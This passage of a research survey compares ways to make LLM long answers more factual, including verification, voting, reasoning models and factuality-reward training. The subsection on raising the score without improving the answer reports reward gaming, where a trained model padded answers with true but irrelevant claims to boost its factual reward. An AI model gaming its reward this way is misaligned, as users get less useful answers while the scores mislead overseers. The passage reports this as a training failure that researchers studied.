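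| Method | Factual precision (%) | Facts | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Questions answered alongside the draft | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Questions answered separately | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Answered separately, then compared | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The full method removed about half of the unsupported facts and few of the supported ones. The shorter answers explain little of the 15.5-point gain in precision, since halving answer length changed precision by only about two points in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

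Lists improved too, but with a greater drawback. On questions like the one about politicians, the best version raised precision from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68. The number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, so someone who wants a complete list might prefer the draft.

Adding "Let's think step by step", which doesn't give the model specific claims to check, didn't help with either task. Llama 2 70B Chat's precision went from 41.3% to 41.1% on biographies and from 12% to 8% on the lists.

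Separate questions work partly because models recall facts better one at a time. About 17% of the names in Llama's lists were correct, compared with about 70% of its answers to individual checking questions. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since saying where a politician was born is easier than naming politicians born in a given city. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked for the same facts in separate short questions and together in longer queries, and still found that almost all models did better on the short questions. In the long queries, accuracy was lower for facts requested later.

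Open questions such as "Where was Bloomberg born?" worked better than yes-or-no questions, because ChatGPT tended to answer yes whether or not the claim was true.

### Newer models and equal computation

Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, compared several ways of using the same five drafts. Their own method aligns the drafts word by word to find shared passages. A second model then groups wordings between those passages that mean the same thing. The method keeps whatever appears in enough drafts, and the second model smooths the result into readable text. The table gives results for biographies written by Qwen2.5 72B.

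| Answer | Factual precision (%) | True facts | False facts | People answered about (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 68.1 | 19.2 | 8.5 | 97 |
| The draft most similar to the others | 69.6 | 19.5 | 8.0 | 96 |
| A consensus written by a model | 69.3 | 20.9 | 9.0 | 97 |
| Atomic self-consistency, at least 2 drafts | 68.8 | 18.8 | 6.1 | 97 |
| Aligned drafts, at least 2 | 71.5 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 92 |
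| Aligned drafts, at least 3 | 79.5 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 85 |

Selecting a draft or asking a model for a consensus barely helped. Aligning the drafts did better, especially when the method kept only content that appeared in at least three of them. But that version gave no answer for 15% of the people, and the original drafts about those people had an average precision of 20%. By the paper's figures, leaving the same people out would raise the precision of ordinary drafts by about 8 points, so much of the improvement came from not answering the hardest cases.

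These comparisons used the same number of drafts but different amounts of total computation. In a smaller sample, aligning the drafts for one biography took about 29 calls to the second model, which read about 13,000 tokens. Ghosh and colleagues also tried a single answer from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, but its precision was only 56.2%. QwQ is a different, smaller model, so this result can't show whether five drafts are a better use of computation than one long chain of thought.

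*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tests more recent models, GPT-5.2 and four open-weight reasoning models, on biographies and LongFact. The model rates its confidence in each claim and makes the doubtful ones vaguer, for example by changing "born in Warsaw" to "born in Poland". The study compares this method with older ones when the answers retain the same amount of information.

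On average, chain-of-verification left the share of unsupported claims 16 points higher than the vaguer wording did on biographies, and 21 points higher on LongFact. Merging five drafts left it 16 and 26 points higher, and telling the model to revise its answer by removing or softening uncertain claims left it 11 and 4 points higher. These figures don't compare chain-of-verification with the original draft, but they suggest that its elaborate procedure has little advantage over a plain request to revise.

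Goren and colleagues also measured time, which allows a rough comparison at equal computation. Their sample was only ten biographies. The error rates are very high because the checker counted a claim as unsupported whenever it found no evidence on Wikipedia.

| Model and method | Time (seconds) | Unsupported claims (%) | Information kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 8.5 | 91.8 | 100 |
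| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 88.5 | 80.1 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort, doubtful claims made vaguer | 79.8 | 80.0 | 63 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 109.3 | 80.9 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 231.1 | 79.3 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort, doubtful claims made vaguer | 281.2 | 76.0 | 92 |

For the smaller model, thinking longer reduced errors as much as editing the claims did, in about the same time and without removing detail. For the larger model, thinking longer hardly helped, but editing improved results by a few points. A stricter confidence threshold lowered the error rate to about 64% for both models, but the smaller model then kept only 36% of its information. Whether working on a draft is better than thinking longer therefore depends on the model and on how much detail the reader is willing to lose.

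### Errors that every draft repeats

Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a vote among five attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 41 is right about 90% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 32% with five attempts and about 10% with 41.

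On hard questions, a small model's most common answer is often wrong, and voting then makes the model less accurate. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting raised the average accuracy of two small models on 198 science problems, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, but lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other. The averages rose because of large gains on a few problems. According to *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), drawing fewer samples doesn't solve this, because the most common answer is still wrong.

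Strong models pose a different problem for voting because their attempts rarely disagree. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) had models answer law-school admission questions five times each. The strongest models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of 1,037 questions. When they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option every time, and voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers. Small models, whose answers varied more, gained 4 to 5 points from voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains from voting on modern models level off early and sometimes reverse.

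*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these repeated errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow, and that four common detection methods work poorly on them. A detector that also used a second model did better.

The same limit applies to long answers. If every draft contains the false claim that jellyfish have no nerves, a method that merges recurring claims will keep it. Requiring claims to appear in more drafts would only remove true details that fewer drafts mention. Chain-of-verification can help if the model makes the mistake only while writing the paragraph and answers correctly when asked about the nerves separately. If it gives the same wrong answer to the separate question, the check will confirm the error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes this risk for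 specialised subjects such as engineering.

Outside evidence can expose such an error if the check is strict enough. Thirukovalluru and colleagues tried checking items against Wikipedia instead of counting how many drafts contained each one. They kept any item that at least one of five retrieved passages appeared to support. On QAMPARI, this kept 41 items per question with 13.4% precision, compared with 7 items and 23.0% precision when they counted drafts.

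## Do reasoning models write better long answers?

An LLM judge preferred the long answers of two reasoning models from 2025 to those of comparable ordinary models, but evidence supported a smaller share of the reasoning models' claims. The models also differed in training, so thinking may not have caused the lower share. In newer models, turning thinking on usually raises scores for health advice by a few points, and in one small model it barely changed scores for writing.

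### Preferred, but less accurate

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ 32B, with ordinary models from the same developers, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 32B. The models answered questions from six collections, including requests for biographies and real questions from chatbot users. VeriScore checked the claims in each answer against Google results, and GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair. The table gives averages over the six collections.

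| Model | Factual precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the ordinary model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4 | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3 | 27.3 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0 | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7 | 27.0 | 55.0 |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on every collection. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the 62% of QwQ's claims that were unsupported were not necessarily all false. The same checker scored both models in each pair, so it shouldn't produce a gap of 10 to 13 points by itself, unless the reasoning models made claims that are harder to confirm, such as statements about why something happened.

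On LongFact, QwQ's answers contained 42.8 supported claims on average, compared with 33.8 for Qwen 2.5. But the precision figures imply that QwQ's answers also contained roughly 33 unsupported claims each, compared with 12 for Qwen 2.5, so there were about two extra unsupported claims for every extra supported one. Length alone probably doesn't explain QwQ's lower precision, since it changed precision by only a few points in Zhao and colleagues' tests. R1 made fewer supported claims than V3, and a smaller share of its claims were supported.

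### What the judge was rewarding

Some of these win rates can't be explained by a judge reasonably accepting errors in exchange for more correct detail, because the winning model didn't provide more. On biographies, R1 gave fewer supported claims per answer than V3 (19.0 against 24.0) and had lower precision (31.8% against 39.8%), but it won 60.3% of the comparisons, its best result on any collection. On Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult prompts, QwQ and Qwen 2.5 gave almost the same number of supported claims (8.8 and 8.9) and QwQ's precision was 9 points lower, but QwQ won 75.7% of the comparisons.

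GPT-4o, the judge, had no search results to consult, and Chen and colleagues point out that even strong models are unreliable at assessing the facts in a long answer. They also prompted it to compare how well the answers followed the instruction. It was therefore probably responding mostly to qualities such as organisation, coverage and tone, and perhaps to length, since QwQ made many more claims in total. R1's training may also have helped, because for general requests it rewarded answers that another model scored as helpful.

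*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning models tend to write in a more structured and persuasive way, which makes their errors harder for users to notice. The results on biographies and Factory-Hard fit this argument. However, Chen and colleagues did not have people rate the answers or check the claims, so it isn't known whether human readers would share GPT-4o's preference.

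How much the split between win rate and factual accuracy matters depends on the question. Someone who asks how jellyfish manage without brains may learn more from a well-organised explanation with one or two doubtful details than from a muddled one without them. A reader of a biography mostly wants facts, so a high win rate there could mean only that the errors were well presented.

### Thinking or training?

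Chen and colleagues suspect that precision fell because reinforcement learning for reasoning models has focused on mathematics and code and neglected facts. Their comparison can't test this because R1 differs from V3, and QwQ from Qwen 2.5, in much of its training as well as in whether it thinks before answering.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks at training more directly, though only with short questions. It measures closed-book accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA and groups the reasoning models by how their developers trained them. Some models learned from examples of long reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning, while others went through only one of these stages. The table shows two comparisons of each kind, with the ordinary model's accuracy before the arrow.

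| Training in reasoning | Models compared | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
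| Examples only | Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Examples only | Llama 3.1 8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

All four models trained both on examples and by reinforcement learning improved on both tests. The three trained by reinforcement learning alone lost accuracy on at least one test, and the five trained only on examples had lower average accuracy across the two. Yao and colleagues found that models with only one stage of training more often repeated the same faulty idea in different words. Those trained by reinforcement learning alone also tended to give a final answer that didn't match their reasoning.

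This supports the view that training matters, but each group contains only a few models, which also differ in size, developer and training data. The finding about complete training is also disputed. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Li and Ng found that reinforcement learning often increased factual errors, even in models that had first learned from examples.

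Chen and colleagues also tested the two models in the top row of the table, R1 and V3. R1 was more accurate than V3 on short questions but less precise in long answers. One possible reason is that a short question asks for a particular fact, which thinking can help the model recall. A long answer leaves open which facts to include, so R1 could recall more facts than V3 and still be less precise if it includes more details that it can't recall reliably. Neither study tested this explanation.

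Goren and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, comparing low and high reasoning effort on ten biographies. More thinking lowered the share of unsupported claims, though only slightly in the larger model. This is weak evidence that thinking does not cause the lower precision.

### Things that don't exist

Reasoning models may be worse at declining to answer when they don't know something. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested 23 models on plausible names for things that don't exist. They made about 62,000 of these names by combining pieces of real terms and names, as in "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked the models short questions about the names, with no limit on the length of the answers. They counted a reply as an error if it supplied information instead of declining.

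Models did much better when asked whether a thing existed than when the question assumed it did. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b made errors on 4% of questions about whether an invented term existed, 55% of questions about what it meant and 73% of questions about where it came from.

Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models made more errors than ordinary ones. Their comparison again doesn't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of training, since it sets gpt-oss-20b and a distilled version of R1 against models from other families. Gemma 3 12B, which they count among the ordinary models, was a large exception, with the highest error rate on almost every kind of question.

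Averaged over four kinds of question about invented terms and names, gpt-oss-20b's error rate was about 49% at low reasoning effort and 36% at medium effort. The real improvement may be smaller, because the figures cover only finished replies, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens before answering.

The questions are artificial, but Jung and Gonen found that models treat invented things much as they treat rare real ones. The rates at which models declined to answer about the two had a correlation of 0.78. This is relevant to long answers about obscure subjects, where declining the whole question isn't the only sensible response. Even among 64 sampled replies that correctly declined, 11 contained a false or invented statement about something related.

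### Long outputs that follow a procedure

Reasoning models have a clearer advantage when a long output consists of steps the model must carry out correctly. Princeton PLI's *How Training for Long Chain-of-Thought Improves General Long-Form Generation* reports results on LongProc, a set of six such tasks with outputs of up to 8,000 tokens. The tasks include copying scattered information from a web page into a table, planning a trip, and tracking what the characters in a story believe.

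Three models that had learned long reasoning from R1's output did better on average than ordinary versions of Llama and Qwen at every output length. At 8,000 tokens, R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored about 9 points higher than Llama 3.3 70B. The largest gains were in a task about following a path through a list of connections, where the main difficulty is finding the right line among many similar ones.

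The reasoning models also had to fit their thinking and output within 16,000 tokens. They did worse on some versions of a number puzzle and the travel task because they ran out of tokens before finishing.

Yao and colleagues also tested R1-Distill-Llama-70B. It gained 9 points on the longest LongProc tasks, but its accuracy on SimpleQA fell by 5 points. These results are compatible because LongProc gives the model a procedure and the information it needs, whereas SimpleQA tests what it remembers. An open-book answer that compiles facts from a long report is more like LongProc than a closed-book explanation of jellyfish is.

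Princeton PLI also found that ordinary models given a systematic procedure in the prompt sometimes matched reasoning models that weren't given one. Reasoning models improved with the procedure too.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Testing the same model with thinking on and off keeps differences in training from affecting the comparison. The broadest recent comparison on long answers is in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), by a team at NAVER, a South Korean internet company. The team compared its own medical model with general-purpose models and ran six of the general-purpose models both with and without thinking.

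Two of the tests require long answers. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations about health, and HealthBench Professional contains 525 that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. GPT-5-mini graded each answer against a physician-written rubric that deducts points for some mistakes. The table also includes MedXpertQA, a hard multiple-choice test. Scores with thinking off come before the arrow.

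| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | MedXpertQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 → 42.3 | 67.9 → 69.2 | 60.5 → 62.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 → 36.1 | 62.4 → 66.5 | 52.6 → 59.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.5 → 29.2 | 44.5 → 52.9 | 35.9 → 51.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.3 → 23.2 | 41.4 → 46.3 | 30.0 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7 → 35.6 | 41.8 → 46.9 | 34.0 → 44.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 → 23.8 | 37.9 → 42.0 | 53.9 → 58.6 |
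| Average change | +2.5 | +4.6 | +10.0 |

Thinking raised the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons on long answers. The average gains on long answers were well below the 10 points on MedXpertQA, but about the same as the average gains of 2.9 to 5.3 points on three easier multiple-choice tests in the same report.

These scores aren't adjusted for length, and longer answers tend to meet more criteria. For every 500 characters beyond 2,000, the usual adjustment subtracts 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. At those rates, the average gain on HealthBench Hard would disappear if thinking made the answers about 320 characters (roughly 50 words) longer. The gain on HealthBench Professional would disappear only if the answers grew by about 1,600 characters.

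With thinking off, NAVER's KMed-31B beat GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard, 41.9 to 38.6. But its answers were more than twice as long, and after adjustment for length it lost, 25.3 to 41.2. NAVER's team published adjusted scores for the general-purpose models only with thinking off, so the effect of thinking at equal length remains unknown.

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, using the same two sets of instructions for writing and mathematics. Thinking had almost no effect on writing.

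| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| HelloBench (long texts) | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| MATH-500 | 86.8 | 96.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 20.9 | 67.3 |

WritingBench can register larger differences than this. GPT-5 scored 85.9 on it, so Qwen3-8B had plenty of room to improve.

Liu and colleagues examined the chains of thought of Qwen and DeepSeek models to find out why. On mathematics problems, the models often checked a result or went back to an earlier step, which helped them reach the right answer. On writing tasks, they mostly divided the work into parts and rarely checked anything. Liu and colleagues argue that drafts are also worth checking for problems such as repetition, wrong citations, factual errors and a misread request. The lack of checking would explain why thinking added so little, and this explanation agrees with the weak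 results from asking ordinary models for a plan.

A model may still reason with thinking off, as in Lei and colleagues' tests. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per competition problem with thinking off and 11,394 with it on. If the same happens in writing, these tests understate the benefit of thinking.

### Gains that hide losses

A small average gain can also hide larger changes in both directions. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared the same models with thinking on and off on TriviaQA, question by question. Thinking corrected some wrong answers but also turned some right answers wrong.

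*HalluWorld* (2026) suggests that thinking reduces errors in describing a supplied text but increases errors in predicting what would happen next. It tests models on situations whose facts are known, including descriptive questions about the text and causal questions about what would follow. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on the descriptive questions but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on the causal ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The paper's explanation is that careful reading is enough to answer a descriptive question, while working out consequences gives the model more opportunities to invent plausible steps.

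These are separate questions, not long answers, but explanations depend heavily on causal statements. If the pattern carries over to long answers, thinking could help a model report a document accurately but make it slightly worse at explaining why the events in the document happened.

### What newer models change

R1 and QwQ are now old models, and their precision figures shouldn't be applied to current ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two much newer reasoning models on long answers. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 after adjustment for length, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. Both models' answers averaged about 3,200 characters, so Astra's advantage doesn't come from writing more.

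OpenAI also tested the models on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported one. The improvement was especially large at very low reasoning settings, which suggests that much of it came from changes to the model rather than longer thinking.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly. It also has no results with thinking off. The card and the NAVER report both show current reasoning models writing good long answers about health, but neither compares the share of supported claims with thinking on and off. That comparison would show whether thinking still makes long answers less accurate, or ever did.

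## Can models be trained to reason usefully before a long answer?

After training, thinking first can improve a model's long answers, even if the model did worse when a prompt merely asked it to think. But in the experiments that measured this, much of the total improvement came from the training itself and appeared even when the model answered without thinking. Rewarding models for correct facts has made their long answers far more accurate, but it is less clear how much of that gain depends on thinking. The largest model trained in any of these experiments has 14 billion parameters.

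### Learning from the better answers

People seldom write down their thoughts before explaining something, so there is little text from which a model could learn to do it. *Thinking LLMs* avoids the problem by judging thoughts only through the answers that follow them. Its method, Thought Preference Optimization, starts with Llama 3 8B Instruct and repeats four steps:

1. The model receives an instruction and writes eight outputs, each with a thought part and a response.
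2. A program removes the thoughts, and a judge model scores the eight responses.
3. The outputs with the best and worst responses form a pair, with their thoughts put back.
4. Training makes the better output more probable and the worse one less probable.

Each round used 5,000 new instructions, and the researchers ran up to four rounds.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs. If c is the chosen output and r the rejected one, training reduces

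−log σ(β log[π(c)/π_ref(c)] − β log[π(r)/π_ref(r)]),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to an output, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference copy, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls when c gains probability relative to r. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the reference copy.

Suppose the question is how jellyfish manage without brains, and two of the eight thoughts mention that jellyfish do have nerves. If those two lead to the best responses, training will make the model more likely to question a premise in its thoughts. However, the signal is indirect, so a useless thought that happens to come before a good response is rewarded just as much.

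Because judges can favour long responses, the researchers also subtracted a penalty for length. They expressed each score and each length in standard deviations from the average of the eight responses, then used score − ρ × length, with ρ usually between 0 and 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, a response one standard deviation longer than average has to score half a standard deviation higher to match a response of average length.

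### How much the thinking added

The experiment has a control that comparisons of finished reasoning models lack, a second copy of Llama trained with the same judge, instructions and method, but to answer without writing out thoughts first. The thinking version had a win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval, against 48.4% for the direct version. On Arena-Hard, another set of user requests, the win rates were 37.3% and 33.0%.

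The untrained model had scored 24.9% on AlpacaEval when answering directly. Training without thoughts therefore accounts for 23.5 points of the 27.6-point improvement, and thinking accounts for the other 4.1. Thinking hurt performance at first, and the thinking version needed two or three rounds to overtake the direct one.

These figures also use each version's best round on each test. After the fourth round, the lead was 2.4 points on AlpacaEval and 5.1 on Arena-Hard. The table gives the best round for every setup the researchers tried, with the direct version before the arrow. ArmoRM is a small model that scores one response at a time, and the Self-Taught Evaluator is a larger one that compares two.

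| Judge used in training | Instructions | Thought prompt | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator | Synthetic | General | 43.6 → 47.6 | 33.2 → 30.6 |
| ArmoRM | Synthetic | General | 48.1 → 51.1 | 31.4 → 32.8 |
| ArmoRM | Human | General | 48.4 → 50.2 | 33.0 → 31.8 |
| ArmoRM | Human | Write and evaluate a draft | 48.4 → 52.5 | 33.0 → 37.3 |

Thinking helped in all four setups on AlpacaEval but in only two on Arena-Hard, so the headline result on Arena-Hard depends on choosing a favourable prompt.

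Longer answers don't explain the gains. After one round, the version that wrote drafts averaged 1,613 characters of thought and 1,431 of response, while the direct version averaged 2,787 characters of response. The two totals are about the same, so this is one of the few comparisons at nearly equal computation.

The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the two versions on 200 instructions in each of 20 categories. Thinking did well in several categories that seem to need little reasoning, including health, marketing and general knowledge. But the ranking of the categories changed a lot with the judge and the thought prompt. Mathematics, reasoning, and language and translation were among the few that improved consistently, so the gains on health and marketing are less certain.

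Training improved the judge's ratings of mathematics answers, but not accuracy on GSM8K, where a program can check the answer. The untrained model scored 79.2%, while the best thinking version, which writes drafts, scored 70.6%. Versions with the general thought prompt stayed at about 78%, but their accuracy fell sharply when they were told to output only the number. One got 10.2% right, compared with 69.7% for the untrained model under the same instruction. These versions could have done the calculation in their thoughts, so the thoughts probably contained little of it. The thoughts had also shrunk during training, from an average of 815 characters to 314. Only 2.2% of the training instructions were about mathematics, so training provided little incentive to calculate in the thoughts.

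Thinking before answering can also introduce factual errors. In one example, a user asks which breed of dog is smallest. The model drafts a sensible answer, the Chihuahua, with an average height of 15 to 23 cm. It then revises the draft to be more engaging, adding that exceptional specimens can reach "a mere 10 inches (25 cm)", which is taller than the average it had just given. A judge that favors lively answers may well reward this kind of thinking.

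### The same comparison on more models

Bhaskar and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment. They used reinforcement learning, comparing several attempts at each request much as DeepSeek had done for R1. A reward model trained on human preferences scored each response. For every thinking model, they trained a counterpart the same way but without thoughts.

Most of the models first learned the format from about 6,000 responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a simulated chain of thought. Their twins learned from the same kind of responses with the thoughts removed. All of them then underwent reinforcement learning on about 7,500 real user requests. Two pairs skipped the examples and started with reinforcement learning. The table gives the twin's score before the arrow. The chat column averages WildBench, AlpacaEval and a newer version of Arena-Hard, and PopQA tests knowledge of obscure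 facts.

| Starting model | Chat | Creative writing | PopQA (%) | MMLU-Redux (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 35.8 → 44.0 | 83.6 → 84.3 | 31.8 → 34.0 | 71.7 → 70.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 31.8 → 39.2 | 72.6 → 75.6 | 21.9 → 22.5 | 73.1 → 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 → 35.4 | 84.2 → 80.9 | 24.5 → 30.3 | 61.2 → 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.0 → 34.7 | 60.9 → 65.7 | 24.4 → 22.8 | 72.8 → 67.3 |
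| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 9.8 → 15.6 | 47.5 → 49.0 | 29.5 → 31.2 | 55.2 → 56.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no examples | 23.5 → 29.0 | 50.7 → 54.0 | 25.2 → 24.2 | 71.9 → 71.8 |

Thinking improved the chat average in all six pairs, by 3 to 8 points. This is the strongest evidence that a model can learn to think usefully before an open-ended answer. The results on short factual questions are mixed. PopQA scores rose in all three Llama pairs but fell in two of the three Qwen pairs, and scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, fell in four of the six pairs.

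The best model, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 58.7% on AlpacaEval, beating Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is almost nine times as large and scored 42.0%. But the version trained without thoughts also beat the larger model, with 45.6%. Training without thoughts added 13.5 points to the starting score of 32.1%, and thinking added another 13.1. Thinking contributed a much larger share of the gain here than in *Thinking LLMs*, perhaps because the model began with thousands of examples of useful thoughts.

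The training reward also matters. Bhaskar and colleagues compared their models with several of similar size that had learned to reason mainly on mathematics. Their own models scored 10 to 25 points higher on average in chat and creative writing.

### A reward for correct facts

A reward model that reflects people's preferences can't reliably tell whether a date is right. Chen and colleagues, who had found that existing reasoning models make more unsupported claims, therefore built a reward around claim checking. During training, VeriScore counts the claims in each answer. With T claims in total and F of them supported, the reward is

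R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ.

The first term is close to factual precision. The second rewards detail, using a logarithm so that each extra fact adds less than the one before. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the influence of detail and of the judge's preference. An output in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

Consider again an answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 and another with 28 out of 40. Without the judge's term, and with natural logarithms, their rewards are:

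| λ | 9 of 10 | 28 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 | 0.683 |
| 0.1 | 1.048 | 1.020 |
| 0.2 | 1.279 | 1.356 |

The short answer ranks higher until λ reaches about 0.127, and the detailed answer ranks higher after that. Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1 whenever they used the judge. If only the detailed answer gets the judge's bonus, it ranks higher than the short one at λ = 0.1 but not at λ = 0.

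VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training that had to check thousands of answers. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids web searches during training by scoring answers with a checklist of facts prepared beforehand and a model that estimates truthfulness.

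Chen and colleagues generated 7,000 training questions, many of which would fit in ELI5, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to think, using its own outputs. The model wrote ten outputs for each of 3,000 questions, with two handwritten examples in the prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest precision for training. They then used reinforcement learning on the other 4,000 questions. The table averages results over six collections of questions and includes a version trained with DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

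| Training | Factual precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Examples | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Examples, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

Precision rose by 23.1 points, and the answers became more detailed. Unsupported claims fell by about half, from 22.1 per answer to 10.8. DPO achieved almost the same precision, but the judge usually preferred the original model's answers to those of the DPO-trained model. Reinforcement learning with this reward was better than DPO mainly because its answers stayed useful.

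The win rate of 54.4% is modest, and most of the margin above 50% comes from two collections, LongFact (65.2%) and biographies (59.8%). On the other four, the win rate was between 47% and 53%. No person rated the answers, but the evaluation used a different judge and different claim-checking models from those used in training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the quirks of one checker.

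### Raising the score without improving the answer

Reward gaming happens when training raises a model's reward in a way its designers did not intend. Chen and colleagues saw it in an early experiment, which produced the answer about Leon Wildes that was mostly about immigration law. The model had written that details of his work were "not readily available".

They then trained the model with different parts of the reward to see which ones prevented this.

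| λ | μ | Factual precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model in the second row scores best of the five on both precision and detail but has the lowest win rate. Choosing a model by those two factual measures alone would therefore have selected the worst one for users. Its answers contained more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

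Adding the judge's term raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. The padding returned when λ was large. The main model uses λ = 0, so its reward does not directly measure detail. The +1 in the first term may have helped keep the answers from getting shorter, because an answer with a single correct claim scores only 1/2, while one with 29 claims, all correct, scores 29/30.

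### Whether the reasoning earned the gain

The original Llama answers directly and had none of this training, so the 23-point gain combines the effects of thinking and training. None of the main comparisons or tests of the reward separates the two by including a model trained with the same reward to answer without thinking. The earlier experiments with twins suggest that such a model would have made a good part of the gain. But those experiments rewarded answers for being preferred, and the share could be different when the reward is for factual accuracy.

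An example from Chen and colleagues fits either explanation. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a founder and a yearly number of emergency visits, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model left all of this out. Chen and colleagues say it used its thinking to check details and leave out uncertain ones. Yet its chain of thought never mentions a founder or a number of visits, so it didn't consider these details and reject them. It does "check" the hospital's address, and concludes that the address should be right because "I've verified it before", though it couldn't look anything up. The training may have made the model less likely to give figures it doesn't know, whether or not it thinks first.

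### Marking doubtful claims

Chen and colleagues' reward scores a lucky guess as highly as a fact the model knows well. In two methods from 2026, the model uses its thinking to record how reliable its claims are before it writes the answer.

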